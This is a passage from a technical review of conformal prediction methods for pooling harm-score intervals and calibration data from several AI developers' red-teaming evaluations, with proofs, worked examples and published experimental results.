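Whether the union is wider than necessary depends on how the populations overlap. When they don't overlap, as in the example, the union is as narrow as possible, because any set that covers 95% of each chatbot's scores must contain at least 19 points of each range. When one developer's interval contains all the others, the union is just that interval, and its coverage is close to 95% for that developer and higher for the rest.

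The union is wider than necessary when the intervals overlap only partly. Suppose two chatbots' harm scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, one centered at 30 and the other at 50. The developers' 95% intervals are 10.4 to 49.6 and 30.4 to 69.6, so the union runs from 10.4 to 69.6. The second developer's interval covers nearly all of the first chatbot's scores above 49.6, which the first developer's interval misses, so the union covers 97.5% of the first chatbot's scores. By symmetry, it also covers 97.5% of the second chatbot's scores. An interval from 13.5 to 66.5 would cover 95% of each chatbot's scores and be 11% shorter than the union.

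Yang and Jin work out which set is the shortest in general. For a given prompt x, let fₖ(y|x) be the probability density of harm score y in developer k's population. We can think of each developer as offering a price λₖ(x) per unit of coverage. Adding a small piece of the scale around y costs its length and brings in λₖ(x)fₖ(y|x) per unit of length from developer k. The shortest set that covers 1−α of every developer's scores contains the values for which the total exceeds the cost:

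h(x, y) = λ₁(x)f₁(y|x) + … + λ_K(x)f_K(y|x) > 1.

The Lagrange multiplier is above zero only for developers whose coverage is exactly 1−α. There is always at least one such developer, because the set could be shorter if every developer had coverage above 1−α. In the example with two normal distributions, the two multipliers are equal and the formula gives the interval from 13.5 to 66.5.

In practice, all the developers use −h as their nonconformity score, with estimates in place of the unknown densities and multipliers. Each calibrates its cutoff on its own calibration set. Because they share a score, their sets are nested, and the union is the largest of them. The 1−α guarantee holds even if the estimates are poor. If the estimates converge to the true densities and multipliers, and few values lie exactly on the boundary, the union's size converges to the smallest possible. The set can still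 have gaps. In Yang and Jin's simulations with continuous outcomes, learning the score made the sets about 22% shorter than a plain union.

A jointly learned score requires much more disclosure than a list of intervals. Yang and Jin estimate the prices from the pooled training data of all sources, which for red-teaming would mean sharing prompts and harm scores. The calibration data can stay private. They also prove that the best prices do not depend on how often each kind of prompt occurs, as long as the prompts used to find them include every kind the developers might face. In principle, the developers could therefore share only their fitted densities and find the prices with a public bank of prompts. But a developer's fitted density predicts which prompts produce harmful answers from its chatbot, and an attacker could use those predictions.

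A combiner that knows the mixture weights doesn't need intervals that are valid for every mixture. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) studies reweighting when the calibration and target data differ only in the proportions of known groups, and gives fairly tight bounds on the coverage lost by estimating those proportions. The reweighting requires the calibration scores, not just the intervals.

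### A developer outside the pool

The union is not guaranteed to cover a fourth chatbot whose harm scores lie between 40 and 50. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026) points out that guarantees for mixtures do not extend to populations outside the mixture class, and that without assumptions no useful prediction set can cover every possible population.

They assume instead that a given prompt has the same distribution of harm scores in every population. This is reasonable if several developers test one open-weight chatbot with different prompts and grade the answers in the same way, but it fails if the new developer has a different chatbot. For each new prompt, their method uses the interval of the developer whose training data contain the most similar prompts. Choosing by similarity is safer than choosing the narrowest interval, because it doesn't involve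 the calibration errors. They bound how far coverage can fall below 1−α, and the new prompts need not be a mixture of the old ones.

For a new chatbot we can assume that the developers themselves are exchangeable, so that nothing distinguishes the new one from the K already in the pool before anyone sees the results. The rank argument for split conformal prediction then works with developers in place of prompts. Let p₁, …, p_K be the failure rates in the pool and p_{K+1} the new developer's rate. Each of the K+1 rates is equally likely to be the largest, or less likely still to be the only largest if there are ties. So

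P(p_{K+1} is larger than all of p₁, …, p_K) ≤ 1/(K+1).

The largest rate in the pool is therefore an upper bound for the new developer with confidence K/(K+1). This is 75% for three developers, 90% for nine and 95% for 19. With fewer than 19 developers, no rule based on ranks gives a finite 95% bound, however many prompts each developer has tested. A two-sided interval from the smallest to the largest rate needs 39 developers for 95% confidence, because the new developer's rate can fall below or above it.

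The combiner has only estimates of these rates. If each developer releases an upper confidence limit that fails with probability β, the combiner can use the largest limit as the bound. This bound is too low only if the new developer's rate exceeds every rate in the pool, which has probability at most 1/(K+1), or the limit for the developer with the highest rate is too low, which has probability at most β. The probability that the bound is too low is therefore at most 1/(K+1) + β. With 24 developers and 99% limits, this is 4% + 1%, which gives a 95% bound. In the earlier example with failure rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, the largest 95% limit was 20.5%. As a bound for a fourth developer, it has a guaranteed confidence of only 70%.

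Exchangeability among developers is a much stronger assumption than exchangeability among prompts. Developers who agree to release intervals may be more careful than those who refuse. A newcomer may have less experience with safeguards, or a more capable model. The combiner also cannot reach 19 by counting several models from each developer, because models from one developer probably have similar training data and safeguards.

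### The next answer from a new developer

An insurer might instead want an interval for the harm score of one answer from the new developer's chatbot. Statisticians have studied the same problem with classrooms, hospitals and laboratory instruments in place of developers. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, assume hierarchical exchangeability, which means that the groups are exchangeable with one another and the items are exchangeable within each group. Items from different groups can have different distributions. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), uses one shared predictor fitted on separate groups. For K calibration developers with nₖ items each, it works as follows:

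1. Give every score from developer k a weight of 1/((K+1)nₖ), so that each developer has a total weight of 1/(K+1), whatever the size of its test set.
2. Give the remaining 1/(K+1) to infinity, in place of the new developer's unknown scores.
3. Let q be the smallest number such that the scores no larger than q carry a total weight of at least 1−α. For a prediction ŷ, the interval runs from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

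If the combiner also had a full set of graded items from the new developer, all K+1 developers would have real scores and equal weights. By exchangeability, the new item's score would be as likely to fall at or below the cutoff as the score of an item drawn by picking a developer at random and then one of its items at random. That probability is the expected weight at or below the cutoff, which is at least 1−α. Replacing the new developer's scores with infinity can only raise the cutoff, so coverage remains at least 1−α. Lee and colleagues also prove that coverage is at most 1−α + 2/(K+1) if no two scores are equal.

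HCP also needs at least 19 developers for a finite 95% interval, because the weight at infinity must not exceed α. With exactly 19, q is the largest error any developer observed on any item, which could be very large if the test sets have many items. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) explains that HCP in effect takes the quantile of the observed scores at level (1−α)(K+1)/K. For a 95% interval, this level is 100% with 19 developers, 97.4% with 39 and 96.0% with 99.

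Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, had already proposed several methods for the same problem, and some of them require much less disclosure than HCP. In "subsampling once", each developer sends one score picked at random. The K scores and the new one are then exchangeable, so ordinary split conformal prediction applies. In "double conformal", each developer sends a high quantile of its scores and the combiner takes a high quantile of those. "Pooling CDFs" is HCP without the weight at infinity. Lee and colleagues compared these methods with HCP in 500 simulations, aiming for 80% coverage:

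| Method | What each developer would send | Guaranteed coverage | 10 calibration groups of 2 items | 50 calibration groups of 5 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | all its scores | 1−α | 85.5%, width 5.4 | 81.3%, width 3.8 |
| Pooling CDFs | all its scores | (1−α)K/(K+1) | 76.6%, width 4.4 | 79.5%, width 3.7 |
| Subsampling once | one random score | 1−α | 81.8%, width 4.8 | 80.5%, width 3.9 |
| Double conformal | one quantile | 1−α | 89.4%, width 5.7 | 96.3%, width 6.3 |

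With 50 groups, using one random score from each worked almost as well on average as using all the scores. But the result depends on which scores the developers happen to pick, so coverage varies more from one calibration to the next. Developers who want to keep their data private may find this acceptable. Double conformal produces intervals that are much too wide, because its proof allows separately for errors within groups and between groups.

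Dunn and colleagues also tried repeating the random selection many times and averaging the p-values. They could prove only 1−2α coverage for this method, because an average of arbitrarily dependent p-values must be doubled to guarantee a valid p-value. Lee and colleagues later showed that the method is equivalent to running HCP on resampled data, so it has the full 1−α coverage if the group sizes are also exchangeable. The doubling was unnecessary because these p-values were not arbitrarily dependent.

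An average over possible new developers can hide a bad result for one of them. If HCP covers 99% of the answers from most chatbots and 20% from a few, the average can still be 95%. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives intervals that, with probability at least 1−δ, cover at least a share 1−α of the new group's items. In its split version, each of the K developers sends the (1−α) quantile of its scores, with the usual correction for sample size, and the combiner uses the ⌈(1−δ)(K+1)⌉-th smallest as the cutoff. The new developer's own quantile would be exchangeable with the others, so it is no larger than this cutoff with probability at least 1−δ. When it is no larger, the cutoff covers at least 1−α of the new developer's items. For δ = 0.05 this again takes 19 developers, and the cutoff is then the largest of their quantiles.

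The procedure resembles the quantile of quantiles for a shared distribution, but most of the uncertainty now comes from the choice of developers. In an experiment by Duchi and colleagues, the groups were 15 electrodes for measuring dopamine, with about 20,000 measurements each. They used five electrodes at a time for fitting and calibration and tested the intervals on the other ten. For δ below 0.33, the split method returned the whole range of possible concentrations, from 0 to 2,000, for every α, because it had only five electrodes to work with, despite their roughly 100,000 measurements.

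If a new developer already has a few results, Duchi and colleagues suggest using them to rescale the cutoff, so that one unusual group in the pool does not widen the interval for everyone. Mallick and colleagues instead include the results in the calibration. If the new developer has ten graded items, their method picks a random developer with more than ten, removes it from the pool, and treats the new developer as if it had a test set of the same size, with only the first ten scores known. The method uses half of the ten items to adjust the predictor and adds the scores from the other half to the calibration scores. The 1−α guarantee holds if the size of a developer's test set is unrelated to the distribution of its results, which would be false if careful developers tested more.

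The newcomer's ten items are too few to calculate a 95% interval on their own. If the other developers have 20 items each, the formula of Mallick and colleagues requires 14 of those developers, including the one removed, to give a finite 95% interval. If they have 5,000 items each, it requires 20 developers, because the ten known scores are then a negligible part of the newcomer's imagined test set.

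## Proofs for methods that share more than intervals

When the developers' populations differ, a combiner that receives only intervals has to use their union, which can be very wide. It can often produce a narrower interval if the developers share more, such as a summary of their calibration scores or a description of the prompts they tested. The methods that use this information don't require identical distributions, but each needs another assumption that links the developers' data to the target.

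### One cutoff from pooled scores

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification*, take a single cutoff from all the developers' calibration scores together. They call this federated conformal prediction (FCP). The developers must share one predictor and one nonconformity score. With K developers and N calibration items in total, the method has three steps:

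1. Each developer sends its calibration scores, or a summary of them, to the combiner.
2. The combiner sorts the N scores and takes the one in position ⌈(1−α)(N+K)⌉, counting from the smallest. Call it q.
3. For a new prompt with predicted harm score ŷ, the interval runs from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

Lu and colleagues assume partial exchangeability instead of identical distributions, which means that with probability λₖ, the new item is exchangeable with developer k's calibration items. This is true, for example, if we pick developer k with probability λₖ and then draw a new item from its population. The populations can differ in any way. The developers' data can also overlap, just as some patients in a medical study attend more than one hospital.

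The theorem applies to one particular set of weights, λₖ = (nₖ+1)/(N+K). The following proof shows where they come from:

1. Imagine that every developer has one extra item, which makes N+K scores in all. Let q* be the score in position ⌈(1−α)(N+K)⌉ of this longer list.
2. Developer k's extra item is equally likely to have any of that developer's nₖ+1 scores. It is therefore at or below q* with a probability equal to the expected share of those scores at or below q*.
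3. The new item is developer k's extra item with probability (nₖ+1)/(N+K). Multiplying this by the share in step 2 cancels nₖ+1 and leaves the expected number of developer k's scores at or below q*, divided by N+K. Adding up the developers gives at least ⌈(1−α)(N+K)⌉/(N+K), which is at least 1−α.
4. The combiner doesn't have the K extra scores. Removing scores from a list can only raise the score in a given position, so q is at least q* and coverage is still at least 1−α.

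If no two scores are equal, coverage is also at most 1−α + K/(N+K). The cutoff is finite if the developers average at least 1/α − 1 items each, or 19 for a 95% interval. A developer with five items can take part if the others have enough to bring the average up to that level.

Developers can send a compressed summary instead of every score. Lu and colleagues suggest a T-Digest, which groups scores into clusters and keeps the most detail at the extremes. If compression shifts the cutoff's rank by at most 0.5% of the list, the guarantee falls from 95% to about 94.5%. The T-Digest still reveals how large a developer's errors are over their whole range. The quantile-of-quantiles method of Humbert and colleagues reveals only one score per developer, but its proof applies only if all developers' scores follow the same distribution.

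### A valid interval that misses one developer entirely

Suppose one developer has 200 calibration items and another has 5,000. Their weights are 201/5,202 and 5,001/5,202, or 3.9% and 96.1%. For a 95% interval, the cutoff is the 4,942nd smallest of the 5,200 scores, so 258 scores lie above it.

If the shared predictor does badly on the small developer's prompts, all 200 of that developer's scores could be among those 258. The interval would then cover 98.8% of new items from the large developer and none from the small one. The weighted average coverage would still be 95.0%, as the theorem guarantees.

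Developer k's miss rate, multiplied by λₖ, counts toward a total of at most α, so the miss rate itself is at most α/λₖ. This bound is 5.2% for the large developer, but it is above 100% for the small one and so gives no protection. Any developer with a weight below α can lose all of its coverage.

Weighting by size is the usual convention in federated learning, where many organisations train a model together. For safety testing, each chatbot's share of users is a better basis, and Lu and colleagues explain how to use other weights. Let mₖ(q) be the number of developer k's scores at or below q. The combiner then takes the smallest q for which

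λ₁m₁(q)/(n₁+1) + … + λ_K m_K(q)/(n_K+1) ≥ 1−α.

This requires knowing which scores came from which developer. If only a range of possible weights is known, the inequality must hold for every set of weights in the range. If nothing is known about the weights, each developer's own fraction mₖ(q)/(nₖ+1) must reach 1−α, so q is the largest of the cutoffs that the developers would have calculated alone. Because the developers share a score, using this cutoff again gives the union of their individual intervals.

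The choice matters a lot in the example. Suppose the large developer's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 20 and the small developer's between 30 and 50:

| Target weights | Typical half-width | Coverage for the large developer | Coverage for the small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By size | 19.8 | 98.8% | 0% |
| Equal | 48.0 | 100% | 90% |
| Unknown | 49.0 | 100% | 95% |

The size-weighted interval is less than half as wide as the others because it gives up coverage for the small developer. An outsider could not tell this from the interval and the words "95% coverage" alone.

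### Coverage within groups of prompts

A mixture can hide poor coverage on one kind of prompt in the same way. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (Wen, Simeone and Xing, 2026) extends FCP to guarantee coverage of at least 1−α within each of several groups, such as weapons prompts and non-English prompts. The groups can overlap, and the combiner can use any known weights πₖ for the developers.

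The method sets each prompt's cutoff by adding up one term for each group the prompt belongs to, rather than using one cutoff for all prompts. A weapons prompt in French gets the weapons term plus the non-English term. To find the terms, the combiner weights each of developer k's scores by πₖ/(nₖ+1) and minimises the total penalty. The penalty is 1−α per point of distance for a score above its cutoff and α per point for a score below it.

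This penalty produces the right coverage in every group. At the minimum, raising the cutoff slightly for all the prompts in one group cannot reduce the total. The saving on the group's scores above the cutoff is therefore no larger than the extra cost on the rest:

(1−α) × (weight above) ≤ α × (weight at or below).

Therefore, at most a share α of the group's weight is above the cutoff. The fit includes the new prompt with a candidate score, so by exchangeability α also bounds the probability that the new prompt's score is above the cutoff.

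Each developer must sort its scores by the exact combination of groups they belong to and send a summary for each combination. Three overlapping groups can produce seven combinations. The full 1−α guarantee applies when the combiner has every score, and compressing the scores weakens it slightly.

Coverage within a group still averages over developers, so the interval could miss all of a small developer's weapons prompts. The developers must agree on the groups beforehand. Wen and colleagues explicitly exclude private groups and groups that emerge later, which would include a newly discovered type of attack.

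*FedCF* (Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2025) aims instead to limit how much coverage can differ between groups. Among prompts that produced a harmful answer, for example, the label "harmful" should be in the prediction set about as often for English prompts as for others. To keep the difference below c without putting the label in every set, K developers together need at least 2K/c items for each combination of group and label. For three developers and a limit of ten percentage points, that is 60 items.

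### Reweighting when only the prompts differ

The target is often a single population rather than a mixture. An insurer may care about the prompts that its own clients enter, or a developer with few graded answers may want to use other developers' as well. Other developers' scores can help under covariate shift, where the populations have different distributions of prompts but a given prompt has the same distribution of outcomes in each.

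The remedy is to give more weight to calibration items that are more common in the target. Let the density ratio w(x) be the density of prompt x in the target population divided by its density in the developer's population. In 2019 Tibshirani and colleagues proposed giving calibration item i the weight

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x_new)).

The method assigns the new prompt's share of the weight to a score of infinity, because the prompt's actual score is unknown. The cutoff is the smallest score such that the scores at or below it have a total weight of at least 1−α. If every ratio is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

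The proof adapts the rank argument to unequal probabilities. Suppose we see all n+1 items without knowing which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one, but under covariate shift, the probability for item i is proportional to w(xᵢ), which gives the weights above. With one developer and known ratios, coverage is therefore at least 1−α.

The developer in the earlier example has 20 calibration errors and a 90% interval with a half-width of 19.5. If jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards) make up 20% of the developer's population but 40% of the target, the ratio is 2 for a jailbreak and 0.75 for any other prompt. If four of the developer's 20 prompts are jailbreaks, including the one with the largest error, the calibration items have a total weight of 20. A new jailbreak raises the total to 22, so at most 2.2 of the weight can be above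 the cutoff. The new jailbreak's weight of 2 is placed at infinity, which leaves 0.2. The largest error has a weight of 2, so it cannot be above the cutoff, and the half-width increases to 27.2.

If 60% of the target prompts are jailbreaks, the ratios are 3 for jailbreaks and 0.5 for other prompts. A new jailbreak then puts 3/23, or 13%, of the weight at infinity. Because this exceeds 10%, the 90% interval is the whole scale, and twenty items with four jailbreaks are too few for that target.

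Now suppose the combiner believes that the share is 40% when it is really 60%. The interval has 90% coverage for the population the combiner assumes, but that population's total variation distance from the true target is 0.2, so coverage for the true target could be as low as 70%. Estimating one proportion is fairly easy, but with free-form text the ratio has to compare the densities of whole prompts, which usually means estimating densities over hundreds of numerical features.

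### Estimated ratios from several developers

When the calibration items come from several different populations, computing the exact weights requires a sum over every possible ordering of the N items, which is not feasible. Plassier, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction under Data Heterogeneity*, use a simpler ratio, the target density divided by the average density of the calibration items, with each developer weighted by its number of items.

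The developers have to exchange information to estimate this ratio. In the version Plassier and colleagues describe, each developer runs its inputs through the first layers of a shared neural network to get a list of features. For every outcome label, it then sends the share of its items with that label and the mean and covariance of their features. With 100 features, this comes to more than 5,000 numbers per label. Competitors could tell from these numbers roughly what kinds of attack a developer tests. If only one prompt had a certain label, the mean would be that prompt's exact features.

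The resulting guarantee is that coverage is close to 1−α, which is weaker than "conservatively valid". Plassier and colleagues prove that for most calibration sets the deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, if the true ratios are known and not too variable. But the constants are large. With 5,200 items and no shift, their bound on average coverage allows an error of about 42 percentage points, and reducing that to one point would take more than 16 million items. Their bound for individual calibration sets is tighter, but it still allows an error of several points with 5,200 items. In practice, they also drop the weight at infinity to avoid recalculating the cutoff for each new prompt, which removes the correction corresponding to the n+1 in the ordinary method.

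*Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (Plassier, Makni and colleagues, 2023) makes the opposite assumption. Under label shift, the share of harmful answers may differ between populations, but harmful answers come from the same distribution of prompts everywhere. The weights then depend only on the share of each label, so no one has to model the prompts. But if the labels are "pass" and "fail", those shares reveal the failure rates, which developers may most want to hide.

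Reweighting also makes coverage more variable, because a few heavily weighted items do most of the work. A common measure is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The 20 items in the example have an effective sample size of 16 when jailbreaks make up 40% of the target and 10 when they make up 60%. A developer with 5,000 prompts has an effective sample size of only 50 if 50 of the prompts resemble the target equally well and the rest get almost no weight.

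Vejling, Mazoyer and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity*, point out that earlier weighted methods correct the average coverage but not this extra variance. Their own method is a weighted quantile of quantiles:

1. For each developer, train a classifier to tell its prompts from the target's. If the two training sets are equal in size and the classifier gives a prompt an 80% chance of coming from the target, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.
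2. Each developer calculates its effective sample size and a weighted quantile of its scores.
3. The combiner takes a quantile of these quantiles, in which each developer's weight is proportional to its effective sample size.
4. The combiner picks the two quantile levels by simulation. It treats each developer's coverage as a draw from the Beta distribution for a sample of size n_eff, and looks for levels that give an average coverage just above 1−α.

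Under the Beta approximation, the coverage of a 90% interval has a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points with 20 equally weighted items and 8.7 points with an effective sample size of 10. The combiner can also choose the levels so that coverage is at least 1−α for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets.

In a one-shot version, each developer sends one quantile and two totals of its weights before testing begins. This reveals far fewer scores than FCP does. However, the developers must still train classifiers on one another's prompts, even if the prompts never leave their owners. Both guarantees hold only in the limit of very large calibration sets, so neither can certify 95% coverage for developers with 200 and 5,000 items.

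### Different chatbots and different graders

Covariate shift is implausible if each developer tests its own chatbot, because one chatbot may refuse a prompt that another answers in full. Even if they all tested the same chatbot, a strict grader might give an answer a harm score of 60 and a lenient grader 40. Reweighting the prompts cannot correct for this difference, because it occurs on every prompt.

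If we treat the prompt and the chatbot together as the input, the relationship between input and outcome could well be the same in every data set, as the assumption requires. But developer 2 has no data on developer 1's chatbot, so the density in the denominator of the ratio is zero for every item in the target, and developer 2's scores are of no use.

A weaker condition is enough, though, because the proof uses nonconformity scores. Only the errors need to have the same distribution for a given prompt. If one chatbot's harm scores average 30 and another's average 50, each developer can fit a predictor to its own chatbot, and the errors around the two predictions may still have the same distribution. The target developer could then use the other's errors to build an interval around its own prediction. The developers could test this condition by running a common set of prompts with the same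 graders and comparing the errors. A mismatch would rule out using the other developer's errors, but a match would support the assumption only for prompts like those in the common set.

Liu, Levis and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Source Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, also think the common-outcome assumption is unlikely to hold in practice. They apply their method to predicting how long children will stay in hospital after heart surgery. One hospital is the target, and some of its outcomes are missing. In a safety evaluation, the missing outcomes would be ungraded answers. Among answers to the same prompt, whether an answer was graded must not depend on how harmful it was.

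Liu and colleagues first treat the case where the assumption holds. The method fits a model of how likely a prompt's score is to fall below any given cutoff, and estimates weights that make the graded items resemble the ungraded target items. It uses the model to predict the share of target scores below the cutoff, then corrects that prediction by the model's error on the weighted graded items. They derive this combination from the cutoff's influence function, which describes how much a single observation changes an estimate.

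The advantage is that the coverage error depends on the product of the errors in the weights and the model, plus a term of order 1/√n. With 10,000 items, if each error is 0.1, or about n^(−1/4), their product is 0.01, or about 1/√n, so even methods whose estimates improve fairly slowly with more data are accurate enough. If either the weights or the model is exactly right, the product is zero. With plain reweighting, an error in the weights can affect coverage directly. But this is another large-sample result, and coverage can be somewhat below 1−α.

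If the assumption fails for some developers, Liu and colleagues use each developer's data to estimate the target's cutoff, then take a weighted average of the estimates. A penalty reduces a developer's weight when its estimate is far from the one based on the target's own data. Their "oracle" guarantee is that coverage approaches 1−α if every developer with a positive weight has the same outcome distribution as the target for a given prompt. The penalty is meant to find those developers, but the theorem assumes that it succeeds.

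That is hardest when the target developer most needs help. If it has only 50 graded items, its own 95% cutoff may by chance cover only 91% of new prompts, so another developer's cutoff whose true coverage is 91% might not look suspicious. With 5,000 items, the difference would be obvious, but the target developer would have little need to borrow.

### Using the developer closest to the new prompt

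The localised method of Hore and colleagues, which uses the developer whose data best represent prompts like the new one, also assumes covariate shift. It avoids estimating the ratio of two unknown densities by adding random noise to the new prompt's features. For each new prompt it works as follows:

1. The combiner moves the prompt's features to a random point nearby and sends both the original features and the new point to the developers.
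2. Each developer reports the average similarity between this point and its training prompts. One simple measure counts the prompts within a distance h.
3. The combiner picks the developer with the highest average.
4. That developer weights its calibration scores by their similarity to the random point, gives infinity the new prompt's own weight, and returns the interval from the weighted quantile.

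Suppose first that the new prompt comes from the chosen developer's population. Given the random point, prompts close to it are more likely to be the original, in proportion to a similarity function that the combiner chose. The density ratio is therefore known up to a constant that cancels, so the weighted interval has exactly the 1−α guarantee, on average over prompts that could have led to that random point.

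If the new prompt comes from another population, the weights are only approximately right. Within a small neighbourhood, the two populations should have roughly proportional densities, and the error is small. For the simple measure, Hore and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − 1/n − 2Lh(1 + 2M/B) − P(the neighbourhood is sparse).

n is the size of the smallest developer's training set. The other quantities refer to an "envelope" population, which takes the largest of the developers' densities at each point and rescales the result to a total of 1. L limits how fast the other densities can change relative to the envelope, and M is the largest ratio of the target density to the envelope's. B ranges from 1, when all developers have the same population, to K, when their populations don't overlap. The target cannot contain kinds of prompt that no developer has.

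The last term is the hardest to control. A neighbourhood counts as sparse if no developer has more than a share t of its prompts there, where t = 2√(2 ln(2Kn)/n). For three developers, t is 53% with n = 200, 13% with n = 5,000 and 1.1% with n = 1,000,000. With 200 prompts, a neighbourhood would have to include more than half of some developer's population to avoid being sparse, so it would hardly be local. Increasing h makes neighbourhoods less sparse but also increases the second loss. An outsider doesn't know L or M either, so the bound shows what makes the method work but doesn't give a usable figure for coverage.

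The developers reveal rather little for any one prompt, and each can use its own predictor. But anyone who can send many prompts could use the similarity reports to map which kinds of prompts a developer has and hasn't tested. The method has a more basic problem if the developers have different chatbots, because the interval describes the chatbot of whichever developer has tested the most similar prompts, which may not be the chatbot that will answer the new prompt.

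### What differential privacy adds and costs

Differential privacy adds enough randomness to a released cutoff to hide any single test item. *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search* (Romanus and Molinari, 2025) finds the cutoff by repeatedly halving the range of possible scores. At each step, the method counts the scores below the midpoint, adds random noise to the count, and keeps the half that appears to contain the quantile.

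The noise may move the cutoff's rank by up to τ places, which lowers the coverage guarantee by τ/(n+1), where n is the number of items. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100, the search has ten steps, and the privacy parameter ρ is 1 (smaller values give stronger privacy). Then τ is about 10, a limit the noise exceeds with a probability of 0.1%. The guarantee for a nominal 95% interval falls to about 90% with 200 items, but only to 94.7% with 5,000. With ρ = 0.1, it falls to about 79% and 94.3%. The guarantee therefore falls most for small developers, because each of their items has more influence on the cutoff.

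A developer can restore the guarantee by aiming for a higher quantile, as in the private version of the quantile of quantiles. Lu and colleagues sketch a private version of FCP without this correction, and its guarantee is slightly less than 1−2α.

Noise in the cutoff protects only the calibration scores. Feature means, classifiers and similarity reports would each need their own noise, which would make the weights based on them less accurate. Differential privacy also does not hide facts about a test set as a whole. If a chatbot fails on 20% of 5,000 prompts, a differentially private estimate of its failure rate will still be close to 20%, because no single prompt has much effect on the rate.

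## Experiments on merging intervals from undisclosed data

When 95% intervals share a target, the theorem for median merging guarantees only about 90% coverage. When the developers' populations differ, the merged interval can miss every item from one of them. Both results describe the worst case, and merging may do much better on ordinary data. Spjuth and colleagues tested NDCP in 2018 with averaged p-values and again in 2019 with median merging. Both times, they split public data sets into parts and treated each part as a separate source's private data.

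### Averaged p-values on five data sets

The 2018 study used five data sets, ranging from 699 to 8,124 items, with yes-or-no outcomes such as whether an email is spam. Spjuth and colleagues kept 20% of each data set for testing and divided the rest at random into two, four or six sources of equal or unequal size. They drew five different sets of unequal sizes for each number of sources and repeated the whole procedure five times.

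The sources used transductive conformal prediction, the original form of the method. It needs no separate calibration set, but it is slower because it refits the model for every new item. For each test item, each source used a random forest to calculate one p-value for "yes" and one for "no". The combiner then averaged the sources' p-values for each label.

Spjuth and colleagues measured validity by squaring the difference between the actual and permitted error rates at each of a series of levels, adding the squares and taking the square root. This measure counts excess coverage as heavily as a shortfall. If the permitted rate is 5%, an actual rate of 1% scores as badly as one of 9%. So their finding that the merged predictions were "less valid overall" does not show whether the merged prediction sets were too cautious or missed too often.

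The claim of conservative validity for α up to 0.5 rests on calibration plots, and the printed plots come from a single random split of the spam data.

The second measure was "observed fuzziness", which for two labels is the average p-value of the wrong label, so lower is better. Pooling all the training data gave significantly lower fuzziness than any other arrangement, although the difference was not large in absolute terms. Merging was not significantly better than using a single source. This is as expected, because the merged p-value is an average, and so its fuzziness is exactly the average of the sources' fuzziness on the same test items. For example, two sources with fuzziness of 0.10 and 0.20 give 0.15. Merging did make the results less variable when there were four or more sources.

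Spjuth and colleagues found no significant difference between sources of equal and unequal size, and concluded that the method should work regardless of source size. The 1−2α guarantee for averaged p-values does not depend on size either. But the lack of a significant difference across five data sets is weak evidence that size has no effect on interval width or observed coverage. All the sources were random samples from one population, so the experiments did not test what happens when a small source differs from the rest.

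How much averaging over-covers can vary a lot between data sets, so the safety margin seen in one may not hold in another. In *Aggregated Conformal Prediction*, Carlsson and colleagues averaged p-values from 100 random splits of the same training data. With the same learning method and a nominal coverage of 80%, the averaged predictor covered 91.7% of test items in a data set of 230 chemical compounds, but only 82.9% in another of 198 compounds.

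### Median merging on the strength of concrete

The 2019 study is closer to the case of developers who release only intervals. Spjuth and colleagues used one data set, in which the task is to predict the compressive strength of concrete. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Set aside a random tenth of the data for testing, which leaves 927 training items.
2. Divide the training items among two, four or six sources.
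3. Have each source fit a support vector regression, calibrate it on its own data and release a 95% interval for every test item.
4. Merge the intervals by the median rule.
5. Repeat everything 100 times with new random splits.

They divided the data in three ways. In the first, the sources were random parts of equal size. In the second, one source had about twice as many items as each of the others. In the third, the sources were equal in size, but one had more than its share of strong concrete.

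The experiments all used an even number of sources, so each median was the midpoint of the two middle endpoints. With two sources, median merging averages the endpoints.

The results for split conformal prediction at the nominal 95% level follow. Widths are medians, in the units of the strength measurements, and "pooled" means one interval from all 927 items.

| Sources | Merged coverage | Coverage of single sources | Merged width | Widths of single sources | Pooled width |
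|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 equal | 96.6% | 94.0–94.5% | 28.6 | 28.1–29.2 | 23.3 |
| 4 equal | 96.7% | 92.1–93.0% | 31.7 | 32.0–33.5 | 23.5 |
| 6 equal | 96.4% | 91.2–92.1% | 33.2 | 33.5–36.7 | 22.9 |
| 2 unequal | 96.1% | 93.8–94.2% | 28.4 | 26.0–30.9 | 23.0 |
| 4 unequal | 97.1% | 92.9–94.0% | 32.1 | 29.4–36.1 | 23.3 |
| 6 unequal | 97.2% | 92.5–93.3% | 35.6 | 31.7–44.9 | 23.3 |
| 2 non-identical | 95.3% | 87.9–93.6% | 27.8 | 25.1–30.6 | 23.0 |
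| 4 non-identical | 96.3% | 90.8–91.7% | 31.0 | 29.9–34.7 | 23.0 |
| 6 non-identical | 96.5% | 88.7–92.0% | 32.8 | 32.6–38.4 | 23.5 |

The merged intervals covered more than 95% of the test items in every row, and more than the intervals from any single source did. Spjuth and colleagues also tried cross-conformal prediction, in which each source divides its data into folds and calibrates on each fold in turn. With this method, the merged intervals covered between 95.9% and 97.8% of the test items.

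The margin above 95% is small in one row, where merging two non-identical sources gives 95.3% coverage over about 10,300 predictions. Even if these predictions were independent, the standard error would be 0.2 percentage points, so the true coverage could be slightly below 95%.

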